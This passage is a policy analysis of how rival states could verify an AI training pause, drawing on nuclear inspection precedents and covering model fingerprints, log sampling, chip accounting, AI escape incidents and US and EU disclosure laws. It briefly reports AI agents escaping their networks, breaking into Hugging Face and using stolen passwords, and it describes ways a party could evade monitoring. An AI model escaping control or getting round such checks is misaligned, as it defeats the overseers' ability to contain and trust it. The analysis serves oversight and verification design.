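On 31 March 1958, days after finishing its largest series of nuclear tests so far, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the other nuclear powers to do the same. This put the American government under political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first wanted to know whether anyone could monitor a ban. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer, studied air samples, sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals, and concluded that a detection system was feasible. Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began, and the talks opened in October.

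The pause therefore started with a shared opinion that inspection was possible, but without any inspectors. Time magazine reported that the West required the Soviet Union to set off no explosion that Western monitoring could detect and to keep negotiating towards an inspection system. A small underground test that looked like an earthquake would have gone unpunished. The American commitment expired at the end of 1959, after which only political caution kept the pause going.

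The moratorium covered only explosions. No government declared its warheads or stopped making them. According to figures the US later declassified, its stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads at the end of 1958 to about 22,000 at the end of 1961. The pause delayed new designs while factories kept producing those that had already passed testing, much as a training pause would let B run more copies of its finished models.

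In Geneva, the two sides argued mostly about inspection. According to Time's chronology of the talks, the Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspections in principle in 1957 but refused to say how many it would allow. By March 1961, the West was offering to accept possibly as few as 12 inspections in each nuclear country instead of a fixed 20, and 19 control posts on Soviet territory instead of 21, according to *Statement by the Prime Minister* by Robert Menzies, the Australian prime minister.

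On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing with an extensive series that included the largest explosion ever set off. President Kennedy, in *White House Statement on Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Weapons Tests*, blamed Moscow for ending the moratorium and recalled his ambassador from Geneva. He had been considering new American tests and soon ordered them. A series that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union was almost certainly preparing it while still negotiating. Western instruments could quickly detect a large explosion in the atmosphere but not the preparations for it.

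Disarmament talks resumed in March 1962 in a new forum of eighteen countries, former American diplomats recall in an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST, 2016). In the summer of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union avoided the argument over inspections by leaving underground tests out of their treaty, since a ban on those would have required inspections. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own equipment.

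The moratorium may have helped by giving negotiators three years to study the detection problem. But the treaty came two years after the moratorium collapsed and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments, so it is hard to give the moratorium much credit.

### North Korea's unfinished inventory

In May 1992, North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, a declaration of its nuclear material that served as a baseline. The IAEA compared the declared plutonium with the waste from separating it. The two did not match, which suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared.

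The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures of a kind normally used to store nuclear waste. According to a United Nations account, the North Koreans had tried to disguise them with trees and other camouflage. Samples from the waste could have shown how much plutonium the country had really separated. North Korea refused access, saying the buildings were military. In February 1993 it rejected a formal demand for a special inspection, and it then announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

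The United States settled the crisis in October 1994 with the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze operations and construction at five facilities in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a review by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), notes that North Korea could keep running some smaller facilities outside the freeze. IAEA inspectors visited most of those several times a year, and North Korea cooperated.

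North Korea did not cooperate with efforts to verify its past nuclear activity. A document from the United Nations (1996) records its position that the IAEA could check the 1992 declaration only after builders had completed a significant part of the reactor project. It also made preserving the evidence for that check conditional on progress with the rest of the deal. The project fell far behind, and in August 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002), which advises American legislators, put the reactors' completion well beyond 2010. It also reported that North Korea probably had enough plutonium for at least one bomb. After almost eight years of the freeze, outsiders could still only estimate how much plutonium North Korea had produced before it. Used fuel containing enough plutonium for another five or six bombs had also stayed in the country.

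The arrangement collapsed that autumn, when the United States accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. A second Congressional Research Service briefing, in November, described Washington's choice between negotiating a new agreement on the secret programme and insisting first on disclosure and inspection. In December, the IAEA's director general warned that restarting the frozen facilities would make the 1992 declaration much harder to check. North Korea expelled the inspectors that month and tested its first bomb in 2006.

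The freeze achieved a lot while it lasted, because inspectors could confirm that the five facilities had stopped. In *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*, Carlson (2020) still argues that any agreed process for reducing North Korea's nuclear capabilities should start with a freeze. The warning for A is that the United States put off the inventory until the end of a long construction project, and the project was never finished.

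### What Iran meant by "suspension"

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), until one part of the gas contains more of the isotope that bombs and most reactors need. An enrichment programme needs workshops for centrifuge parts, a plant that makes the gas, and halls where the centrifuges run. In September 2003, after the discovery of activities that Iran had hidden for years, the IAEA's governing board asked Iran to suspend all of this work. Iran agreed in November, and inspectors sealed the equipment at its pilot plant in Natanz.

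Iran and the IAEA disagreed about what the suspension covered. The IAEA's February 2004 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, records that Iran had assembled about 120 more centrifuges since the suspension began, on top of the 800 it already had. Iran then promised to stop assembling centrifuges and making parts for them. In June, the IAEA reported that three private workshops were still making parts because, they claimed, the state had not paid them enough compensation for stopping. Iran was also about to test its production line for uranium hexafluoride (UF6). The inspectors calculated that the test would use about 100 kg of material, and they considered this production. Iran replied that its suspension had a clearly defined scope that did not include UF6.

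On 18 June 2004, the board called on Iran to correct these shortcomings. Five days later, Iran announced that it would resume making centrifuge parts and assembling centrifuges. By October it had assembled 135 new rotors, the spinning part of the machine, which brought the total at Natanz to 1,274. It refused to let inspectors seal them, and the IAEA reported in November that without seals its monitoring of this work was not effective.

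That report also shows that a declaration can be correct without being complete. The inspectors had accounted for all the nuclear material Iran had declared, but they couldn't yet conclude that there was no undeclared material. They had reason to be cautious, because Iran's supposedly full declaration of October 2003 had left out its work on a more advanced centrifuge. Iranian officials blamed time pressure, an explanation the agency found hard to understand.

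In November 2004, after a year of argument, Britain, France and Germany negotiated a much wider suspension with Iran in Paris, which inspectors could check. IAEA's *Communication dated 26 November 2004* (2004) reproduces the text, which lists the manufacture and import of centrifuges and their parts, the assembly and testing of centrifuges, and all production at conversion plants. Iran still asked to keep 20 sets of parts for research. *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* (ElBaradei, 2004) reported that Iran had dropped its plan to test them and that inspectors had trained cameras on them.

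The suspension lasted about nine months. Under the Paris text, it was voluntary and would continue while the parties negotiated a long-term arrangement. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, the Europeans hoped to persuade Iran to give up enrichment altogether, while Iran regarded the suspension as temporary. Better inspection could not have settled that disagreement. Iran restarted conversion in August 2005, the talks broke down, and Iran resumed enrichment in early 2006.

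In the Belfer Center's *Suspension of Nuclear Activities Is Not End of Diversion Risks*, Nusbaum argues that nobody had properly defined suspension in technical terms, and that a suspended enrichment plant needs closer inspection than a working one. Some gas stays in the pipes when the machines stop, and the operator can misreport how much. Workers can rearrange the pipes under cover of maintenance, or take hard-to-buy parts to a secret plant. Nusbaum therefore wants inspectors to be present throughout the shutdown, seal the feed system and confirm that the operator has cut the power. A paused data centre would need similarly close inspection, because its owner could move idle chips to another building.

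### From suspension first to an interim deal

In May 2006, the United States offered to join the European talks with Iran, but only after Iran suspended enrichment and let inspectors verify the suspension. This condition is the closest precedent for A's demand. The United Nations Security Council soon made suspension a legal requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* lists it among the demands in several resolutions between 2006 and 2010. Iran refused, and by late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and was enriching some of its uranium to nearly 20 percent.

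The demand plausibly helped in the long run, because the resolutions allowed other countries to impose the sanctions that eventually made Iran want a deal. The precondition also cannot explain the whole delay, since the Obama administration dropped it in 2009 and a deal took four more years. However, the demand did not stop any centrifuges, and it left American diplomats out of most of the talks while the programme was still small.

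The interim deal of November 2013, by contrast, let Iran keep enriching uranium to 5 percent, as it had throughout the talks. Iran agreed to stop enriching above that level, to dilute or convert its stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, and to install no more centrifuges. Inspectors got daily access to its two enrichment plants, and Iran received limited sanctions relief. The negotiators settled the limits and the inspections together, so each limit came with a way to check it. The deal did not resolve old questions about past weapons research, but it held, with extensions, until a comprehensive agreement in July 2015. That agreement began to break down after the United States left it in 2018.

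### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Inspectors depend on "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where nuclear material is and what has happened to it, which they maintain with cameras, seals and regular visits. The record in Iran broke in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspections had been almost daily before the attacks and that Iran then stopped admitting inspectors.

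Inspectors resumed some visits under an arrangement reached in Cairo that September, but only to undamaged sites. Iran stopped carrying out the arrangement after the United Nations reimposed sanctions later that month, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. A second war began in February 2026. Inspectors have since worked only at the Bushehr power plant, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained about this in a statement, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

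As of mid-November 2026, the IAEA could not say where Iran's most enriched uranium was or what condition it was in. The last estimate was 440.9 kg, enriched to as much as 60 percent, while bomb-grade uranium is enriched to around 90 percent. The agency also did not know where another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium was. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly stresses that the 440.9 kg is an estimate for 13 June 2025 rather than a current inventory, and that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, explains that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit.

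The parties now disagree about who should act first. The four Western governments argue that no state may suspend its inspection agreement unilaterally. Russia, China and Iran say full inspections can resume only after the attacks and threats end, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, proposes small technical steps that could also build confidence for a wider agreement.

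Iran's objections may be sincere, convenient or both, but they closely fit Coe and Vaynman's security requirement. Military action has twice followed IAEA findings, and Iran accuses its attackers of hiding behind the inspectors' legal authority. When the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the programme, Iran suggested that the money could tempt inspectors to spy.

### South Africa's reconstructed inventory

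South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That autumn it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material without mentioning that much of the highly enriched uranium had come from weapons. Inspectors had to decide whether the inventory was complete, even though the plant that made the uranium had closed in 1990.

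Inspectors relied largely on the daily operating records of South Africa's enrichment plant to calculate how much enriched uranium it could have produced over more than a decade, and compared the result with the material on hand. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the country's nuclear bombs. The IAEA brought in weapons specialists, and the government let them visit any place they had reason to inspect and talk to people who had worked on the programme. The agency found the declared amounts consistent with the records, within the uncertainty of the calculation, and found no sign that South Africa had kept a bomb.

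Even with this help, the reconstruction had limits, because the government had destroyed the weapon designs and many related papers before the announcement. Inspectors had to rely on production records, physical evidence and interviews. The government also had strong reasons to cooperate. It no longer wanted the weapons, it wanted to end its isolation, and it gained nothing unless other countries believed it. The case shows that inspectors can reconstruct an inventory after the fact. It offers little evidence on whether a pause would hold during hard bargaining, because South Africa had finished disarming before the inspectors arrived.

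| Case | What stopped | What outsiders knew of existing stocks | Who checked | What happened to the talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Nuclear explosions | No declarations; warhead production went on | Each side, from a distance | No agreement before Soviet tests ended the pause; partial treaty in 1963 |
| North Korea, 1994–2002 | Work at five facilities | A declaration that did not fit the evidence | IAEA, at the frozen sites | Deal collapsed over a secret uranium programme |
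| Iran, 2003–05 | Enrichment, with a disputed and changing scope | Declared material accounted for; completeness uncertain | IAEA, with gaps until late 2004 | Failed because the sides wanted different outcomes |
| Iran, 2013–15 | Higher enrichment and new centrifuges | Well known at declared plants; past weapons research unresolved | IAEA, daily at two plants | Led to the 2015 agreement |
| South Africa, 1991–93 | The whole weapons programme, before inspections | Incomplete account at first, then largely reconstructed | IAEA, with wide access | No talks depended on a pause |

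### How far the analogy holds

Nuclear inspectors rely on a simple sum. For any site and period,

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of uranium, receives 20, ships 30 and ends with 85, then 5 kg is missing. This check works because uranium can't be in two places at once. It works for chips for the same reason, but not for model weights, because someone can copy them to another site without anything going missing from the first.

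The chip count has to be exact, though. Nusbaum notes that the IAEA lets a plant write off 0.2 percent of the material it processes as unaccounted for. The same allowance on B's 40,000 chips would be 80, more than the 64 the ministry needs. Inspectors can count chips one by one, unlike gas in a pipe, so they would have no good reason to grant such an allowance.

Nuclear work also leaves traces that are hard to remove. Inspectors in Iran wiped surfaces for dust and found uranium enriched to 36 percent, almost all of it in one room of a workshop, although Iran had declared no centrifuge enrichment above 1.2 percent. Such traces can still be lost. After Iran demolished every building at Lavisan-Shian, a former military research site in Tehran, the IAEA warned that its clean soil samples from the site proved little. Even the best case for inspecting an AI model is worse than this, because running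 a model leaves no comparable residue and the evidence is mostly computer logs that belong to the party under inspection. South Africa also kept its own records, but inspectors could check them against uranium they could weigh.

An inventory of models would also go out of date faster than one of uranium. Negotiators can still use a 17-month-old estimate of Iran's uranium to judge roughly how much they have to look for. A list of B's models compiled 17 months ago would leave out most of what mattered. A break in inspections that nuclear negotiators could work around might therefore make an AI baseline useless within months.

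The production of AI chips is easier to monitor than the production of centrifuges. Iran made centrifuge parts at nine declared sites, some military and some private, and the IAEA called such work inherently difficult to verify. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and they need enormous factories, so inspectors have fewer places to start counting. But ordinary businesses buy AI chips in large numbers, while few have a legitimate use for an enrichment centrifuge.

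Some nuclear disputes were about drafting and timing, so A can learn from them even though AI models are very different from plutonium. Iran and the IAEA argued for a year about what "suspension" covered, and A and B could have the same argument about whether "training" includes a small post-training run. North Korea bargained over preserving old evidence, and B could do the same with its logs.

Five episodes, two of them in Iran, are far too few to show how often a pause succeeds. Iran's politics also changed between its two episodes, along with the terms. Iran had elected a more confrontational president just before the 2005 talks failed. Hassan Rouhani, who became president in 2013, had led the country's nuclear negotiations ten years earlier, and by 2013 sanctions were hurting the economy. Nobody can therefore say how much of the later success came from negotiating limits and inspections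 together. The record also leaves out any secret programmes that were never discovered. A can use these cases to identify ways a pause can fail and to confirm that a willing government can reconstruct its inventory, but not to estimate how likely B is to comply.

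## What should be disclosed and monitored about deployed systems?

Inspectors in South Africa could weigh uranium, but B's declaration would mostly describe software. Its list of two models and three data centres reveals little about what the models can do or who is using them. No two governments are known to have exchanged a fuller declaration, though the elements of one already exist in American state laws, research proposals and the lessons of the 2026 incidents.

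### The contents of a baseline declaration

A and B first have to agree on which models to cover. The laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, so a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

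A compute threshold is easy to state, but it misses small models distilled from large ones. A and B could also require the declaration of any model that reaches an agreed score in hacking or AI research, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. B would then have to test its models, with good scaffolds and large token budgets, to know which ones to declare. This is more work for B, but A needs the test results anyway.

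| Item | Why A needs it | What it exposes | A less revealing form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above the threshold, released or not | Shows how close B is, and so how long A would have to respond to a breakout | B's best unreleased capabilities | Score ranges on agreed tests |
| Checkpoints (saved versions) | Fixes a starting point, so that later training shows up | The pace and methods of B's training | Digital fingerprints only |
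| Where copies run | Tells inspectors where to go | Targets for thieves and bombers | Exact sites for inspectors, a total for A |
| Who uses them | Separates customer service from military planning | Customers and secret agencies | Types of user |
| Tools and permissions | Shows what a model can do without more training | Operations and weak points | Broad classes, such as web access or control of machinery |
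| Compute for inference and for internal research | Shows whether chips freed by the pause go into research | Business plans and costs | Percentages, rounded |
| Known incidents | Shows which systems B has failed to control | Security holes | Date, system and effect first, details after repairs |

The Institute for Progress has a similar list of what American companies should publish about automated AI research. The most useful item for A would be the difference in test scores between a company's public and internal models, because A could then stop guessing B's internal capabilities from its chatbots. The list also includes how often people review the work that companies delegate to AI, and how companies divide their compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning, other research and customers.

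That last figure is useful in a pause because a change in it can be informative even if the level is not. Suppose B declares that it uses 60 percent of its chips for customers and 20 percent for research, with the rest idle. If research has risen to 40 percent three months later while customer use has stayed the same, A knows that B has moved its idle chips to research, though B may not have broken a ban on training.

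### How a fingerprint commits B to a model

B can prove later which model it had on the first day without showing the model to A. It does this with a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Changing one number among the billions in a weights file changes its code just as thoroughly. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its code or to make a second file with the same code.

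The exchange has four steps:

1. On the first day, B combines the weights file W with a long random number r and calculates the code c = H(r, W).
2. B gives c to A and keeps W and r.
3. In the fourth month, inspectors ask for the model behind c. B loads W and r onto an isolated computer in its own building.
4. The computer calculates the code again and reports only whether it equals c.

If the codes match, B had exactly this file on the first day. B can't substitute a weaker model for the inspectors' tests, and if the model now in use has a different code, B has changed or replaced the model since then. Without the random number, A could calculate the code of every published model and check whether B's was among them. A short entry such as "64 chips" would be even easier to guess.

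In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes that each party commit to its models in this way both during and after training. The commitments would cover every checkpoint, its training data and the scaffolds, and at least one independent body would hold them. Some harmless changes would give a model file a new code. For example, engineers often store weights at lower precision to save memory, so B would have to register each conversion and let inspectors repeat it.

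A matching code proves that the file is the one B committed to. Inspectors still have to run the model to find out whether B described its abilities truthfully. The code also doesn't prove that B declared every model. If B has three models and hands over codes for only two, both will match, and the check will not reveal the ministry's model.

Commitments do make an omission harder to explain away. If A obtains a copy of the third model from a defector, and B can't produce a commitment for it, B can't claim to have declared it. B could try to get around this by handing over thousands of codes on the first day, most of them for junk files, and hiding the code for the ministry's model among them. A should therefore require B to label each code with the model's name, size and location, and to let inspectors open any of them at random.

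### Monitoring after the first day

The declaration can become a list of approved models, with B agreeing to run no others above the threshold. Cankaya includes models used only internally in such a list and suggests making a standard set of tests the condition for joining it. The list would not be enough, because B could use an approved model for a forbidden purpose. For example, the ministry might be running the same weights that a shopping assistant uses. Cankaya considers this kind of misuse the hardest violation to detect.

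Inspectors therefore need activity logs that record which model ran, on which chips, when, for which account and with which tools. B can keep the logs and give A a fingerprint of each day's entries, and inspectors can later open a random sample. If 2 percent of the entries are false and the inspectors can recognise a false entry, a sample of 100 will include at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87 percent

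If only 0.16 percent of entries are false, the same as the ministry's share of B's chips, the same sample has only a 15 percent chance of including a false one. Inspectors would need to sample about 1,260 entries to raise that chance back to 87 percent. This is feasible if software checks the entries. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of computing jobs a day.

B can be deterred even if detection isn't certain. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the rule that a cheat who wants to stay hidden will hold back if the chance of being caught times the penalty is greater than the expected gain. But inspectors can only sample entries in the logs B has declared. If the ministry's computers don't write to those logs, sampling has no chance of detecting what they do, however many entries the inspectors open. Cankaya proposes independently recording traffic on the network cables of monitored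 data centres, which would deal with gaps in their logs but not with an undeclared building.

Giving each agent an identifier would help when one is found in someone else's network. The operator's outgoing connection could attach a registration number to every request, and a neutral office could look up who was responsible. Agents that have escaped their intended network can also avoid that connection, so an identifier might not have helped Hugging Face in July. It would mainly help investigators identify ordinary traffic, leaving them fewer unexplained agents to pursue.

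Incident reports need a deadline, and its effect depends on when the clock starts. Under a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach almost four weeks sooner, but the rule would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. A and B could reduce that delay by requiring regular searches of stored logs.

Employees may know about a system that doesn't appear in any log. California protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the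 report. Other employees keep the state's ordinary whistleblower protection.

None of this protects someone who tells a foreign government. An official in B's ministry who told A about the undeclared model would probably be a spy under B's law. A and B could instead name the joint inspectorate as a lawful recipient of such reports, which would require B to change its secrecy laws. Few governments would willingly do so for military staff, but it is more realistic to ask this for employees of commercial laboratories.

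B would also have to keep the declaration up to date. The American state laws provide for summaries of internal risk every three months, which is slow for a company like Anthropic that has been finishing a new model every month or two. A better rule would require an update before B first uses a new or retrained model internally, moves a model to a new site or gives it a new class of tools. A wait like Anthropic's 14 days would leave enough time for the update.

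### When an undeclared system turns up

Suppose A's inspectors find a model on a server in B's second data centre, and it matches none of the fingerprints. B may have forgotten it or hidden it, or an agent may have copied it there. Cankaya warns that the threat of detection will no longer deter cheating if B can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but that false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if A treats every anomaly as cheating.

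Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on increasing levels of disclosure and investigation, and to test the monitoring system to learn its usual false alarms. The draft leaves the details open, but a workable version could require B to isolate the system within a day, preserve its memory and logs, and explain the system within three days. Inspectors would then compare the explanation with records that B had committed to before the discovery and could not have rewritten since.

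A system left out by honest mistake usually still appears in the company's billing records under its normal name, and the staff who run it don't know that they should have reported it. After OpenAI's overlooked checkpoint, A should expect omissions like this. If B had perhaps a month to add forgotten systems without penalty, it would report many of them. Repeated errors after that would be a reason for more inspections.

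If B has lost control of an agent, the logs should show actions that no person ordered, such as using stolen passwords or copying files to an unusual place. The agent may have harmed B's own systems too. The urgent task is then to contain it, and A may have to help, for instance by blocking its traffic. B could send a warning through the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026. Punishing B for reporting an escape promptly would discourage it from reporting the next one.

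Deceit takes some organisation, so investigators would look for a separate budget, instructions to keep a system off the list, deleted logs, or a server disguised as something else. Any one of these may have an innocent explanation, but several together are hard to explain innocently and would justify A in suspending its side of the pause.

The categories can overlap, and B has a reason to blur them. B could deliberately send an agent into A's networks and claim that the agent had escaped. A should therefore require the same containment and access to logs whatever B says about its motives, and settle blame afterwards. If B refuses to preserve the logs, that is evidence that the release was deliberate, since an operator who had really lost control would need them.

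### What present law obtains

Several laws already make AI companies report on deployed systems, although their authors had public safety in mind and not talks between rivals.

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Companies that follow the code send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework, a report on each model and notice of serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with California, where developers publish comparable information. By January 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the code. Meta and the large Chinese developers had not, but the Act still binds them if they offer their models in the EU.

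California's law served as the template for the other two states. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a March 2026 amendment that brought New York's law close to California's, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois followed on 7 July. It is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

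The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a promise by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported at the time.

| Instrument | Who reports what to whom | Internal use | Timing and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers send safety frameworks, model reports and serious incidents to the AI Office | Uncertain for models never put on the market | Duties since August 2025; Act binding, code voluntary |
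| California SB 53 | Large developers send risk summaries every three months, and all frontier developers report incidents within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Yes, through the risk summaries | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same summaries, and incidents within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services; large developers also disclose their owners | Yes, through the risk summaries | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
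| Illinois SB 315 | The same summaries to the state's emergency agency; incidents within 72 hours to the agency and the attorney general; a published audit | Yes, through the risk summaries | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties on 1 January 2028 |
| White House accord | Six companies promise controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Not clear from press accounts | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary and unenforceable |

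The three state laws define large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means practically every major developer in the world. But an American state would struggle to collect a fine from a company in China, and a model that the company never offered abroad might be outside the law.

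The reports on internal use would not serve as a baseline declaration because they only summarize a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and do not list its models, copies, users or chips. California also lets a developer send the summaries on another "reasonable schedule" instead of every three months. The state keeps the summaries confidential, and a foreign government has no right to see them.

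The definition of an incident is narrow too. California requires a report when a model's escape or the theft of its weights causes death or injury. It also requires one when a catastrophic risk causes harm, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under this definition, OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without triggering the law, according to the Institute for Progress. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition, so their 72-hour deadline would start only after an unusually serious event.

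None of these laws would cover the ministry either. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a developer as a person or a nongovernmental organisation. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the EU's Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A and B would need a separate agreement for the systems that worry them most.

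The audits in Illinois come closest to an inspection. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may forbid note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has complied with the law, and the state gets a redacted copy. A developer could pass the audit without anyone counting its models. But the terms of access are a useful precedent, because they let an outsider read confidential material without taking any of it away.

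Two federal bills would go further on internal systems. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential summaries of internal risk for the Department of Commerce and incident reports within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can greatly speed up AI research. Neither had become law when the Institute for Progress described them in August. President Trump also signed an order in June setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

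The state laws may not last in their present form. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. A negotiator who relied on state reports to fill in an American declaration could lose that source if the challenges succeed in court.

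### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies object that disclosure would reveal their methods to competitors. The Institute for Progress replies that leading American and Chinese laboratories probably already know most of the general technical facts, such as how performance grows with compute. It also thinks the public interest in automated research outweighs commercial sensitivity, although it makes an exception for new breakthroughs and opposes a legal duty to publish this information. This reply is persuasive for test scores and rounded percentages but weaker for details of training, which Anthropic removed from METR's November report partly because they could help others move faster. A declaration doesn't need those details, because fingerprints can record the state of a model at a given date without revealing how it was made.

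Security is a more serious objection. An enemy could use a list of sites and models to decide what to steal or bomb, and Iran's experience since 2025 will discourage others from publishing one. Cankaya proposes keeping confidential data, including encrypted copies, inside the monitored building and releasing only results in a format agreed beforehand. Cankaya published the draft to invite criticism, and nobody has yet shown that such a system would withstand a hostile state. Until someone does, B could reasonably give exact locations to a small joint team and only totals to A.

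The objection about cost has already changed the laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original bill but complained that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York and California both dropped the independent audits that earlier versions of their bills required. The California State Assembly's analysis of one draft had allowed time for the young auditing industry to grow. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors in Illinois, because few accountants or safety researchers have both audit experience and an understanding of AI safety.

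Inspectors for A and B would come from the same small group of people. The burden on companies looks manageable. Latham & Watkins expects those that already comply with California's and New York's laws to need only modest changes to meet most of Illinois's rules, apart from the audit requirement. The penalties are also small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about what OpenAI has been spending every two days to search its records for incidents.

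Some items in the declaration would be much harder and riskier to disclose than others. B could provide fingerprints of its commercial models, test scores and a breakdown of its compute use within weeks, mostly from records its companies already keep. Logs from inside the ministry would take much longer to negotiate, and B might never agree to them. For the ministry, A could start by asking for the number of chips and a sealed fingerprint of each model. These would commit B to a statement about the ministry's system that inspectors could test if B later let them in, though they would not show what the system does.

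## How can inspectors check that declared chips are not training?

Suppose B lets A's inspectors into its three declared data centres. The pause forbids training, but B's 40,000 chips still serve customers, whose prompts and files A should not see. The inspectors therefore have to rule out a large training run without reading everything the chips process.

They don't have to account for every chip. A current AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and manages perhaps 40 percent of that in training, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If B used all its chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, it would need

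10²⁶ / (40,000 × 720 hours × 1.44 × 10¹⁸) = 2.4 months

If inspectors could account for 99 percent of the chips' time, B would need 20 years to complete the same run in the remaining 1 percent. Smaller runs are much harder to exclude. At $2 per chip-hour, Xiaomi's $2.6 million of reinforcement learning is 1.3 million chip-hours, which B could fit into that 1 percent within five months.

The owner proves what each job was and shows that the jobs add up to the full capacity of the data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this approach compute accounting.

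Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could support showing that declared chips are not training. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use equipment attached from outside, with taps that copy network traffic and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to work if the others fail. In July 2025, they judged that the layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until much more research had been done.

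### Seals, counting and cameras

The simplest way to stop a chip from training is to switch it off. B's staff would shut down the racks that customers don't need and disconnect their power and network cables. Inspectors could check this without needing to see any code or data. They would record each chip's serial number, seal the racks and the switchboard, and come back unannounced to check the seals.

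If B sealed the half of its chips that Gan assigns to capability research, 20,000 chips would sit idle. At $2 per chip per hour, B would lose about $350 million a year in rent. B could still break the seals, but A would know immediately and would have its full response window.

Inspectors can count the chips that keep running and install cameras to make sure they stay where they are, but neither measure reveals what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start doing both immediately if given access. They warn against ignoring small sites, because several data centres with about 5,000 chips each might be able to share a large training run.

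### Power and network traffic

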